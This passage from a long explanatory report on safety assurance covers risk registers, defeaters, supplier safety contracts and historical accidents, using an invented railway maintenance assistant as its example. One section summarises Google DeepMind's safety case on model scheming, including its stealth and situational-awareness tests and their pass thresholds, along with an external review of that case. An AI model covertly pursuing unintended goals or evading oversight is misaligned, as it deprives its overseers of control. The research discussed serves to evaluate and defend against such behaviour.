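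In one of Talbot's examples, a workshop rates the risk of someone slipping on a wet kitchen floor as "unlikely", then raises the rating after finding more than seven cases in ten years of incident reports. Talbot also wants every entry to specify what could happen, the cause, what is at risk and the consequence. That would help the integrator, because nobody can sensibly rate a risk described only as "AI failure".

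Some of his replies are weaker. He writes that adding the two band numbers gives the same priorities as multiplying them, but 5 + 1 and 3 + 3 are both 6, while 5 × 1 is 5 and 3 × 3 is 9. He also points out that a matrix doesn't show what period it covers or whether a risk could change overnight, which is the main thing a reader needs to know about a hosted model.

Talbot's defence is convincing for wet floors, where a group can use records to correct its first guess. A workshop on the hosted model has no records of the next version to check its guess against. The workshop could still be worthwhile if, for example, someone mentioned that the track inspection software runs on the same model. But unless somebody writes that down, a regulator who did not attend will see only the green 5.

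### What three official inquiries found

The Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case that listed hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent inquiry, wrote in the summary of the UK government's *The Nimrod Review*, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". BAE Systems was the defence company that carried out the first two phases of the work. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The labels accurately recorded unfinished work, but they did not stop people from treating the safety case, the best opportunity to prevent the accident, as a "tickbox" exercise.

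BP's risk register for the Macondo well had a "health and safety" category, but the engineers put no risks in it. The well blew out on 20 April 2010, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. According to the official investigation published by BSEE, the US regulator for offshore safety, the engineers had listed 23 risks in a spreadsheet instead of using the tool BP recommended. They filed all 23 under cost, production or schedule, and entered even a problem with controlling the well as a cost.

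The team did not use the register to analyse risks after 20 June 2009, ten months before the explosion, so the register covered the design of the well but not the daily work of drilling it. In the final weeks the team made several decisions that saved time or money and increased the risk. For example, it fitted six centralisers, which keep the steel casing in the middle of the hole, instead of 21. An email about that decision included the words "we'll probably be fine". The investigators found no evidence that BP had formally assessed the risks of these decisions.

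The UK government's national risk assessment was much larger, and the government kept it up to date. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* examined the 2014, 2016 and 2019 editions, each of which had two scenarios for human infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, pandemic influenza would kill 820,000 people, while a new disease other than influenza would kill 200. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

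The figure of 200 came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. In 2013 a committee of experts had described an event of this kind as "likely", but warned that it could not yet be more exact about its probability or severity. The entry contained an estimate anyway. The Inquiry concluded that the entry had implied that planners did not need to prepare separately for any pandemic other than influenza. It rejected the argument that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19, because SARS and MERS had already shown that another coronavirus might spread on that scale.

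The Inquiry found other faults that could easily occur in the integrator's register:

- The national assessments mostly treated each emergency separately, although one emergency, or the response to it, can cause others.
- They repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, did not receive one and is not satisfied that it ever existed.
- Northern Ireland's health department did record, in its 2018/2019 register, that poor planning might leave the health service unable to cope with an emergency. It took too little action, reportedly because it lacked the resources.

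### Faults of the tool and faults of its use

A better form would not have made BP's engineers reopen their spreadsheet or given Northern Ireland's health department more money. *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) attributed the deeper causes of the Nimrod accident to organisation and management. An integrator could make the same mistakes with even a well-designed register by leaving entries open indefinitely or updating them only before an audit.

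The register's format contributed more to the failure over Covid-19. The national assessment grouped risks around a single "reasonable worst case scenario" with figures for its impact and likelihood. Officials could have chosen a worse scenario than SARS, and the Inquiry treats their choice as a significant error. But the experts had advised that they could not give an estimate, and even a careful official would have struggled to enter that advice in the register. Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible unit in the Cabinet Office, told the Inquiry that her unit lacked the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios.

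The 2022 edition includes broader disease scenarios, and the UK government says it has since opened the process to more challenge from outsiders. Outsiders may notice when a number has no evidence behind it, but they can do less about a form that requires a number.

The false SARS plan is an especially useful warning for the maintenance assistant. The entry for the hosted model lists "planners read each schedule" as an existing control. The integrator cannot check this unless the railway shares its logs, but a reader would reasonably assume that somebody had confirmed it.

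### Registers and risk models for AI

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed how well existing risk management methods work for the most capable general-purpose models. They think a register should record the scope, assumptions and method used to identify the risks, and every later change. Such a record would have shown readers of the UK assessment that the figure of 200 came from one outbreak.

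They also found that companies have no standard way to list the parts an AI system depends on, or to say who is responsible where those parts meet. Some organisations have proposed an *AI bill of materials*, which would list the parts like the ingredients list on a food label. Without one, the integrator could leave the search tool out of its register and no reader would notice.

Ziosi and colleagues also warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. Its examples include the single word "moderate" and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. Ziosi and colleagues found little specific guidance on how to show uncertainty or describe a risk that could cause harm in many ways.

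Krisper would abandon matrices and use numbers throughout. In the method he recommends, analysts estimate a plausible range for each factor, and a computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges to calculate how often losses exceed a given size. Researchers have begun to build models of this kind for AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe a framework in which analysts choose a typical scenario, divide it into steps and estimate how likely each step would be without AI. They then use test results and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes each step, and combine the steps into an overall risk. Another team has applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack.

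The integrator could also break a derailment into separate steps: a misread report, a gap in the fixed rules, a planner who misses the error and an inspector who misses the crack. Listing the steps would show the integrator where it has evidence and where it has none. It could then improve the steps it controls, which a single score does not help it do.

The method becomes misleading when someone has to invent a range. Suppose two analysts agree that the assumption about the hosted model has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, but have no evidence about how likely an accident would be if it did. One guesses that the chance is between 0 and 1 per cent, and the other between 0 and 100 per cent. If each treats every value in the range as equally likely, the first calculates an average yearly risk of 0.00005, half the integrator's target, and the second calculates 0.005, fifty times the target. Taking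 more random draws would not resolve the disagreement. Krisper also concedes that a missing factor is hard to detect with either kind of method.

### The EU's register of technology suppliers

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. This register starts from suppliers instead of hazards. Firms must mark the services that support critical or important functions. For those services, they also list the main subcontractors, say how hard the supplier would be to replace, and state whether they have an exit plan. Supervisors collect the registers and can see where many firms depend on the same supplier.

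A similar register would show the integrator and the railway that the track inspection software and the assistant run on the same hosted model, provided its entries went far enough down the supply chain. Its questions about replacement and exit would also prompt them to plan for losing that model. The same questions would have prompted customers of Claude Fable 5 to make such plans before its 19-day suspension in June 2026.

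The register is less useful when a service continues but changes. Its standard templates record contracts, functions and locations, but not which version of a model a supplier is running or whether the supplier can replace it without notice. A supplier could replace the model under the same contract, and every entry in the customer's register would still be correct.

### A register of what nobody understands

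*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *residual-incomprehension register*, a list of things that the decision-maker does not understand. For each item, the decision-maker records how well they understand it (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether their decision depends on understanding it.

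If the decision does not depend on the missing knowledge, the gap is "felicitous ignorance" and needs no action. If it does, the decision-maker has three options: learn more, rely on someone else and explain why that trust is justified, or not make the decision. Unlike a matrix, this register allows the answer "not at all" and specifies what follows from it.

The team tried the idea on an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. The agent uses Google's Gemini 2.5 model. The company has to decide whether to pay for the safety controls and evidence that a later decision to deploy would need. Three of the entries show how the register works:

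- The decision-maker understood only the role of the model's internal architecture, but judged that only its results mattered. The gap needed no action.
- The decision-maker partly understood the ways in which the agent might misbehave, which nobody could list in full. The decision did depend on this, but the decision-maker relied on an argument that the controls would limit the harm whatever the hazard turned out to be.
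- The decision-maker did not understand at all how the company had arrived at its target of 1 in 10,000. The decision depended on that too, so this gap could have stopped it.

The reasoning behind the entry about misbehaviour also applies to the railway's independent inspection team, which can catch a dangerous schedule without knowing why the assistant produced it. The integrator could mark its ignorance of the hosted model's internals as harmless as long as that team has its own instruments. Once the inspection software runs on the same model, the answer to the second question changes from no to yes, even though the integrator understands the model as well as before.

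That answer is still a matter of judgement, and people who want to launch a product have a reason to answer no. The RobotCorp entry on architecture includes the claim that only the result matters, followed by "IIUC" ("if I understand correctly"). Another part of the trial has "None identified" under gaps in understanding, although the notes beneath it include the worry that any evaluation of the AI may be inadequate. The trial was a role-play by researchers, who have designed but not yet tried tests of the decision-maker's understanding. It shows that people can fill in the register, but not that they make better decisions with it.

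The integrator may also understand a risk without being able to control it, such as the risk that the provider replaces the model next week. Barrett and colleagues don't ask who can change each item, so the integrator would need to add that question.

### A better entry for the hosted model

The integrator can keep the owner, the history and the planned action from its original entry, and could replace the score with the fields below. The trial of 2,000 schedules is the same invented trial used in the readiness rating.

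| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who can change it | The provider and the company that hosts the model, without the integrator's consent |
| Would the integrator know? | Only if the provider announces the change or the fixed tests detect it |
| Upper limit on dangerous errors | Tested version: 0.0015 per schedule. Next version: **none** |
| Evidence for the limit | A trial of 2,000 schedules at two depots |
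| How well the integrator understands it | Its role only |
| Does the safety claim depend on it? | **Yes**, because the track inspection software uses the same model |
| Controls and last check | Fixed rules: tested in January. Planners' reading of schedules: **never checked** |
| Effect on the top-level claim | Raises the lowest defensible limit to about 0.01 a year, a hundred times the target |
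| Accepted by | Nobody yet |

The field for who can change the risk shows when someone outside the integrator controls it, and an entry of "none" shows when a limit is missing. A blank would be less clear, because it might only mean that nobody has looked yet. The integrator must not let its software convert "none" into a 5, or leave the risk off a chart because it has no score.

A manager with forty entries still needs to know which to read first. The integrator could start the list with the entries that the safety claim depends on, putting those with the worst consequences at the top. The Royal Academy of Engineering similarly advised the UK government in 2021 to set priorities more by impact and preparedness than by likelihood, which is often hard to judge with confidence.

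Engineers might write "none" too often to save themselves the work of finding a limit. The field for the top-level claim discourages this, since every missing limit makes the product look less safe until someone finds evidence or adds an independent barrier. It also addresses what went wrong with the Nimrod's hazards, as long as the company forbids releasing the product while "Accepted by" is empty. The person who signs would have to put their name beside a risk a hundred times the target, so they would probably first ask for the inspection team to get its own instruments back.

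## How can a safety argument record doubts that cannot be removed?

The integrator's improved register entry for the hosted model ends with "Accepted by: nobody yet". Before signing, a manager would want to know which claims in the safety case depend on the model, what could be wrong with them and what the engineers have done about it. Engineers can record this in the argument itself by attaching each doubt to the claim, evidence or reasoning step it threatens. A doubt recorded this way is called a *defeater*.

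*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a method built around defeaters, which are reasons why an argument might be wrong. Engineers construct an argument without logical gaps, search for defeaters, and then make an explicit decision about each remaining doubt.

### An argument without gaps

In many safety cases, the sub-claims support the claim above them but do not guarantee it. In Assurance 2.0, steps should be deductive, meaning that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. Suppose the integrator argues that the assistant is safe because its engineers have dealt with misread defects, outdated manuals and crews sent onto open lines. That follows only if nothing else about the assistant could injure anyone. The integrator therefore has to add a *side-claim*, "these are all the hazards", and support it with a hazard analysis. A reviewer can then challenge the side-claim.

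Evidence also has to connect properly to the claim above it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate "something measured" from "something useful", using the example of American warplanes in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. This seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but the count included only planes that had survived. Abraham Wald, a statistician, realised that planes hit in the engines were less likely to return, and advised armouring the engines. The integrator's test results could mislead in a similar way, because they are accurate measurements of a version that may no longer be in service.

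The evidence should also be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure of this is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where *e* is the evidence and *c* is the claim. Suppose the hosted model passes its monthly tests, and an unchanged model would do so 99 per cent of the time. If the tests never use the abbreviation for a cracked rail, a new version that misreads it might still pass 90 per cent of the time. The measure is then about 0.05, so a pass is almost worthless as evidence that the model still reads defects correctly. If the tests do use the abbreviation, the new version might pass only 5 per cent of the time, and the measure rises to 0.9. These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high". Even a rough rating would show the integrator which test to add.

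### Doubts inside the argument

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) write in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that a defeater can start as something as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until someone investigates it, their software treats the claim the defeater points to as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that claim, up to the top-level claim. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the safety case does not yet show that it is.

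If the investigation shows that the doubt was mistaken, the engineers keep a record so that later reviewers need not repeat the work. If the doubt was right, they have to change the argument or the product. They may instead accept it as a residual doubt, but only if they can show that the likelihood of having misjudged it, combined with its worst possible consequences, is below a threshold of concern. Bloomfield and Rushby use four grades:

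- A *significant* doubt is above the threshold by itself, so engineers must remove or reduce it.
- A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might not be. Ten might be acceptable and a hundred not.
- Minor doubts are *manageable* as a group if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- *Negligible* doubts are trivial even when there are many of them.

A finished safety case may contain only negligible doubts and minor ones that are manageable.

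### Indefeasible confidence

The aim is *indefeasible* confidence, which means that the engineers have dealt with every doubt they found and are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Some doubts can remain, provided that the engineers have examined each one and made a conscious decision about it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) add that this confidence is lost "when there may be doubts that we do not know about".

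Nobody could literally meet that condition, because nobody can list a doubt that has not occurred to anyone. A careful reviewer could have called the safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider indefeasible in good faith during the five years before anyone found the gap in it. In practice, "indefeasible" describes how thorough a search has been, so a reader needs to know who searched and for how long.

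The method also requires more knowledge than the integrator has. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their account mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls. They say justified confidence needs "near-complete understanding" of how the system works. The integrator has that understanding of its fixed rules but not of a model on another company's servers.

### Confidence from removing doubts

In *eliminative argumentation*, engineers list the reasons why a system might be unsafe and try to refute each one. The approach goes back to Francis Bacon's account of scientific reasoning in 1620. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed it in *Eliminative Induction* as a basis for deciding how much confidence a safety case deserves. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as "absence of doubt", so confidence grows as engineers eliminate doubts.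 On this view, another thousand tests add little if they address a doubt that earlier tests have already removed.

Engineers can use eliminative argumentation within Assurance 2.0 by attaching the exact opposite of a claim to it as a defeater and then refuting the defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful use of the method on the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used a version of it for a 2018 certification. The company said the method made its safety case "more honest", but auditors had also accepted the six cases it prepared by other methods between 2010 and 2016.

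Some engineers express confidence in a safety argument as *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of doubts identified (called defeaters) and *x* is the number resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that nothing defines how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. If a team has resolved one of four doubts and the other three are serious, its score is 1|4. If it then identifies and resolves 16 trivial doubts, its score rises to 17|20, even though the three serious doubts remain.

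*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each doubt, what they assumed, and how badly the doubt could damage the argument. The reasons matter most for dismissed doubts, because they let a reviewer check whether the dismissal was justified.

### Four doubts about the hosted model

One claim in the integrator's safety case is "the hosted model behaves as it did when tested". The four defeaters below are invented examples.

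| Doubt | What the integrator did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tests ran on the model developer's servers, but the product uses another host | Repeated every test through the product's own host and settings | Removed |
| The tests may lack abbreviations that some depots use | Collected reports from every depot and added the missing abbreviations | Reduced |
| The model words its explanations differently each time | Confirmed that dates, places and tasks appear in fixed fields and that crews never see the explanations | Accepted |
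| The provider can replace the model without notice, and nobody has tested the next version | Found nothing that it could do alone | **Fatal** |

"Reduced" is only a temporary status for a doubt. A depot could invent a new abbreviation next month, so the integrator has to record the smaller doubt that remains and grade it. The doubt about wording is negligible because, even if the integrator has misjudged it, the worst outcome is that a planner is confused.

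The doubt about replacement defeats the claim but does not necessarily rule out the product, and no amount of testing today would remove it. In the invented RobotCorp trial, which reused a Google DeepMind safety case for a customer's product, Barrett and colleagues recorded a similar doubt, that continued use of an AI agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. They left it open, rated it high and noted that more evidence or better arguments could not resolve it. They also write that an unresolved defeater shows where a case needs further evidence or argument, but that cannot be true of this one.

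The integrator could change its claim to state that a named version of the model behaved as tested through a named host, and that if the model changes, the railway's inspection team keeps the yearly risk of a serious injury below 1 in 1,000. The second part will be unsupported until the team stops using inspection software that runs on the same model.

### Accepting a doubt that another company controls

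Bloomfield and Rushby's categories of residual doubt cover faults in the reasoning or the evidence. In their 2025 study of confidence in AI safety cases, Barrett and colleagues suggest adding *contextual doubt*, which comes from outside factors that affect safety but are beyond the developer's control. The possibility that the hosted model might be replaced belongs in this category.

They also found that accepting such doubts can involve circular reasoning. A developer cannot test a model's ability to carry out kinds of cyberattack that nobody has invented, so it might rely on monitoring to catch them after release. If there is a residual doubt about the monitoring, someone has to assess the risk before accepting it, which requires estimating the harm from attacks that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument relies less on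 predicting each hazard.

A doubt can be negligible even if an outside party controls its source. For example, the provider controls outages of the hosted model, but the railway can judge their consequences. The doubt about replacement could also become acceptable if the inspection team had its own instruments, because that doubt would then add only 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, a tenth of the integrator's target. Whether a tenth is small enough depends on the threshold, which the integrator should set before doing the calculation.

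As long as the inspection software shares the model, the integrator has no upper limit on the harm, so the doubt is significant. Splitting it into several minor doubts, one for each type of defect, would not help, because a single update could make them all come true at once.

According to Feakins and colleagues, in established safety practice a *risk owner* decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. For the maintenance assistant, the risk owner would have to sign the improved register entry, which gives no upper limit on errors for the next version and lists a defensible yearly risk that is a hundred times the target. The entry should also name the events that would cancel the acceptance, and the risk owner needs the authority to withdraw the product.

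British safety regulation allows a risk owner to stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. That would be hard to argue here, because giving the inspection team its own instruments would lower the defensible limit about 250-fold. Even if the argument succeeded, a signature accepting the doubt would not be enough under Assurance 2.0, which does not allow a significant doubt to count as residual.

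### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind trains and runs its own models, so it has far more control than the integrator. But its published safety case on *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) still left doubts without a recorded decision. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, claims that the tested models could not cause severe harm even if they were misaligned.

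They argue that a model would need two abilities to cause such harm. The first is "top human-level stealth", the ability to avoid detection under the kind of oversight that employees normally have. The second is "basic situational awareness", an understanding of its own circumstances that it could use. If a model lacks either, the claim holds. The models passed two of five stealth tests and three of eleven awareness tests. The team considers the case valid for a tested model and its immediate successors unless the model passes both at least four stealth tests and at least nine awareness tests.

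The team calls these thresholds "inevitably somewhat arbitrary". It defines top human-level stealth as the 95th percentile of human ability, but to pass a stealth test a model only had to beat the average of the better half of the people who tried it. This lower bar is cautious because it makes the tests easier for a model to pass. The team chose it because few people had taken the tests, only five in some cases, which is too few to show what the most capable humans can do.

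### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., April 2026) assesses the case as it applied to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield, one of the paper's co-authors, helped create. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and for listing some of its own defeaters.

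The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's own tests, but only weakly supported the claim that matters to safety, that the model lacked them in real use. The two team members who did this weighing found that it forced them to examine the evidence closely, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

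One of the reviewers' main concerns was the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had described the support for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. As counterexamples, they cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

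CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike case also involved a supplier's update harming its customers. Both events show that one bad change can cause great damage before anyone stops it, which weakens the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. But both were accidents, so they do not show that a deliberate saboteur would escape notice.

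The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not shown that the model used its full abilities in the tests. They thought that tests of behaviour alone could not justify such a high-stakes decision, and that DeepMind should have provided evidence about its development process and organisation.

The reviewers lacked much of the information they needed. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, and it was unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory attached to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers had no hazard analysis, and they could not tell whether Google had used the safety case when it decided to release the model, although the model's published documentation cites the safety case.

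DeepMind said its case would hold in the near future despite the defeaters it listed. But it did not estimate the risk from those defeaters or explain why that risk was acceptable, as the final step of Assurance 2.0 requires. The reviewers also asked for an account of what behaviour would invalidate the case, since DeepMind is actively improving many of the abilities that the case says its models lack. The pass marks partly provide this, but only if someone keeps rerunning the tests.

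DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft. The reviewers report no response from DeepMind to the findings in the body of the review. They applied the standards for a release decision, so some of the gaps matter less if the case was only a research exercise. They also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

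### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues criticized AI safety cases more broadly. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in other industries, but that record is no justification if the researchers leave out the methods those industries rely on. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because test planes did not crash. They think that much AI work relies too heavily on the equivalent of the test flight.

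One reply to this criticism is that advanced AI is too new for the old methods. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative techniques may not transfer, but they see no such obstacle to hazard logs or named risk owners. Another reply is that some researchers deliberately limited themselves to release decisions and said their framework could be adapted to training. OpenAI's September 2026 paper is about training, so the field may already be moving toward covering it. The criticism is harder for an integrator to answer, because another company made the engineering decisions behind the hosted model and may not disclose them.

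Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" on developers, who should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. The worry is that someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will stop looking for signs that it isn't. Barrett and colleagues describe how this could happen through *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. For example, a team might test for a dangerous ability with tasks that are unlikely to reveal it.

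Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", in which a safety case merely approves a decision already made. They say a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. Barrett and colleagues accept that the writers will be biased, and they want opponents with the opposite bias, as a court has a prosecutor as well as a defence lawyer. They propose that the team that wrote the case attack it first, followed by colleagues who did not write it and then by outsiders. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system, partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

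The comparison with a court works only if the prosecutor can see the evidence and a judge can stop the release. DeepMind's reviewers had little access to unpublished information and no power over the decision. Yet they identified many of their concerns when they first read the case, before the structured review began, so even a brief outside review may be worthwhile.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could write a *countercase*, a full argument that the system is unsafe. This is easier than writing the safety case, because the team needs only one strong defeater. For the maintenance assistant, that defeater could be the provider's freedom to replace the model.

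## How do other industries assure components they did not make?

The integrator found no way to deal on its own with the provider's freedom to replace the hosted model. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices also depend on parts that other companies designed. They usually have the supplier write down what the part does and under what conditions. They must then show that their own product meets those conditions.

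### Guarantees and assumptions

A *safety contract* pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G that the component meets whenever A holds. The supplier provides evidence for this, and the integrator has to show that A holds in its own product. If A is false, the supplier has not broken the contract, whatever the component does.

Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, use the fuel gauge of a heavy road vehicle as their example. A driver who trusts a wrong gauge may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control once the engine stops. A sensor in the tank produces a voltage, which electronics and a small program convert to a percentage. A second program, the fuel level estimator, smooths the percentages because fuel sloshes. The estimator's supplier might guarantee an accurate level if the sensor readings are accurate and timely. The integrator then needs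 evidence that they are, which could come from the sensor maker's own contract.

The sensor reader's guarantee is a formula:

level = 100 × (reading − empty reading) / (full reading − empty reading)

The program rounds the result down and keeps it between 0 and 100. Suppose, using invented readings, that the sensor gives 200 for an empty tank and 1,000 for a full one, so 600 means 50 per cent. The manufacturer fits the same program to a lorry that runs on liquefied petroleum gas, which needs a different type of sensor. If the new sensor gives 400 for an empty tank and nobody changes the settings, the gauge will show 25 per cent when the tank is empty. The program has calculated what its supplier promised, but the supplier had assumed a float-type sensor, and nobody checked that assumption in the new lorry.

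Graydon and Bate would add two fields to each contract, one for the strength of the evidence and one for whether the guarantee might still change. For example, a supplier may know how much memory its program used in one earlier product, with one compiler and one processor. That figure helps an engineer choose between components, but a safety case for a different processor needs a new measurement, so the contract should mark the old figure "informative only".

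### Connecting one company's argument to another's

A contract covers only one component, so the integrator still has to fit that component into an argument about the whole product. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) shows how to do this for aircraft in which many applications share the same computers. Engineers had often reassessed the whole safety case after a change because they could not show which parts were unaffected.

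Kelly divides the safety case into modules. Each has a published list of the claims it supports, the evidence and context it uses, and the claims it needs supported elsewhere. When an argument relies on a claim supported in another module, the writer draws an *away goal*, a box that states the claim and names that module. For instance, the integrator's safety case could contain the away goal "the inspection team keeps the yearly risk below 1 in 1,000", which names a module written by the railway.

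A contract between the modules then records which claims match and which conditions the engineers have checked for consistency. Two modules that are each sound may still be incompatible, for example if one assumes an operating temperature of 10 to 20°C and the other assumes 20 to 30°C.

Kelly tests the idea on a system with two applications, A and B, and a separate module about how they interact.

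| Change | Arguments the engineers must revise |
|---|---|
| They rewrite A, which still keeps every promise in its contracts | Only the argument for A |
| They rewrite A so that it interacts with B differently | The arguments for A and for the interaction, but not for B if the interaction module still supports the same claims |
| They change how the shared computer manages memory | Possibly all of them, including the top-level argument |

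The first row shows the most that a contract can save. The saving depends on evidence that the applications cannot interfere with each other, for example by overwriting each other's memory. Someone also has to know that A has changed and check that it still meets its side of the contract. *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* (Bate and Kelly, 2003) similarly describes a contract between two components as something to revisit when either changes.

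The wording of an away goal affects how much a supplier can change without forcing the customer to revise its argument. Kelly recommends stating the result, such as "applications cannot overwrite each other's memory", rather than the mechanism that achieves it. The supplier can then improve the mechanism and provide new evidence only for its own module.

A group of British aerospace companies tried the method on an aircraft system in 2006, with Ministry of Defence funding. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that the engineers struggled with Kelly's contract tables. The tables had no place to explain why one module's claim was enough to support another's, and that explanation may take a complicated argument. The group proposed replacing each table with a short argument that links the two claims.

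The engineers also saw that a limit deep in a supplier's argument can matter to the customer. In their simplified example, one module's main claim is that the computer's partitions keep applications apart, but a note lower down restricts the claim to partitions p and q. A customer whose application runs in a third partition has no evidence that it is protected. The engineers therefore have to copy such notes into the contract, so the customer needs to know more about the supplier's argument than its main claim.

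### What suppliers hand over

Few suppliers give customers a complete safety argument. Under IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic systems, they provide a *safety manual* with the information a customer needs to use the part safely. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that the manufacturer knows how its part fails, but has no direct knowledge of the system around it, the conditions there or the resources for maintenance. The customer integrating the part knows those things but typically not the details of its design, so both companies have safety work to do.

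The OPC Foundation requires manuals for equipment that uses one of its industrial communication standards to include a failure rate for each safety connection, instructions for setting up and testing the device, and a way to calculate the response time.

Many buyers look for a certificate instead, which can be a mistake. IEC 61508 does not require certificates, and anyone can issue one. The 61508 Association warns that a figure on a certificate may apply only to the best case, and advises buyers to check which hardware and software versions the certificate covers. A product with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply with the standard.

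In the car industry, a chip maker may sell the same microcontroller to many manufacturers before it knows what they will build. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, allows the chip maker to develop the chip as a *safety element out of context*. The chip maker assumes a plausible set of safety requirements, designs the chip to meet them and gives its customers a list of *assumptions of use*. One might be that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it stops responding. The carmaker has to compare the list with its actual design. If they don't match, either the car or the chip has to change, and engineers must assess the effects of that change.

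Railway signalling tracks such conditions more strictly. Under the European standard EN 50129, a supplier's safety case lists *safety-related application conditions*, such as a maximum interval between inspections. Whoever writes the safety case for the larger system must show that the system meets each condition or pass it on in writing to the next user.

The maintenance assistant is not signalling equipment, so EN 50129 probably wouldn't apply to it, but the integrator could copy the rule. The railway would then have to meet the condition "Planners read and correct each schedule" and provide evidence that it does. At present this is an assumption in the integrator's files, and the railway may never have seen it.

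### Software of unknown origin

Sometimes the supplier provides hardly any evidence. A company that makes infusion pumps may want to use a commercial operating system whose developer never intended it for hospitals. IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, calls this *software of unknown provenance*. The term also covers older software without adequate development records.

For software that someone else developed and that could contribute to an injury, the standard requires the pump maker to identify the exact version and specify what the software must do and what hardware and other software it needs to run properly. The pump maker also has to check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could endanger a patient. The standard does not require it to reconstruct how the supplier developed the software.

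The pump maker must then consider what happens if the software fails anyway. IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to assume the software will fail, with a probability of 1, when they assign it a safety class, which determines how strictly they must treat it. They can justify a less strict class by showing that something outside the software, such as a mechanical valve that caps the drug's flow, limits the harm.

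The integrator's calculation set the probability of harm at 1 once an assumption had failed. The medical standard applies that probability one step earlier, to the software failure, so a manufacturer with evidence about the valve can still argue that the patient is unlikely to be hurt. The manufacturer doesn't need a failure rate for the operating system, but it does need to know that the valve will work when the operating system fails.

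### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. Its guidance unit, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement, was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The official inquiry, reported by Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, established the following chain of events:

1. A routine for aligning the guidance unit before lift-off kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 had needed this in case of a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 did not, but the engineers had kept the feature so that the two rockets' software would match.
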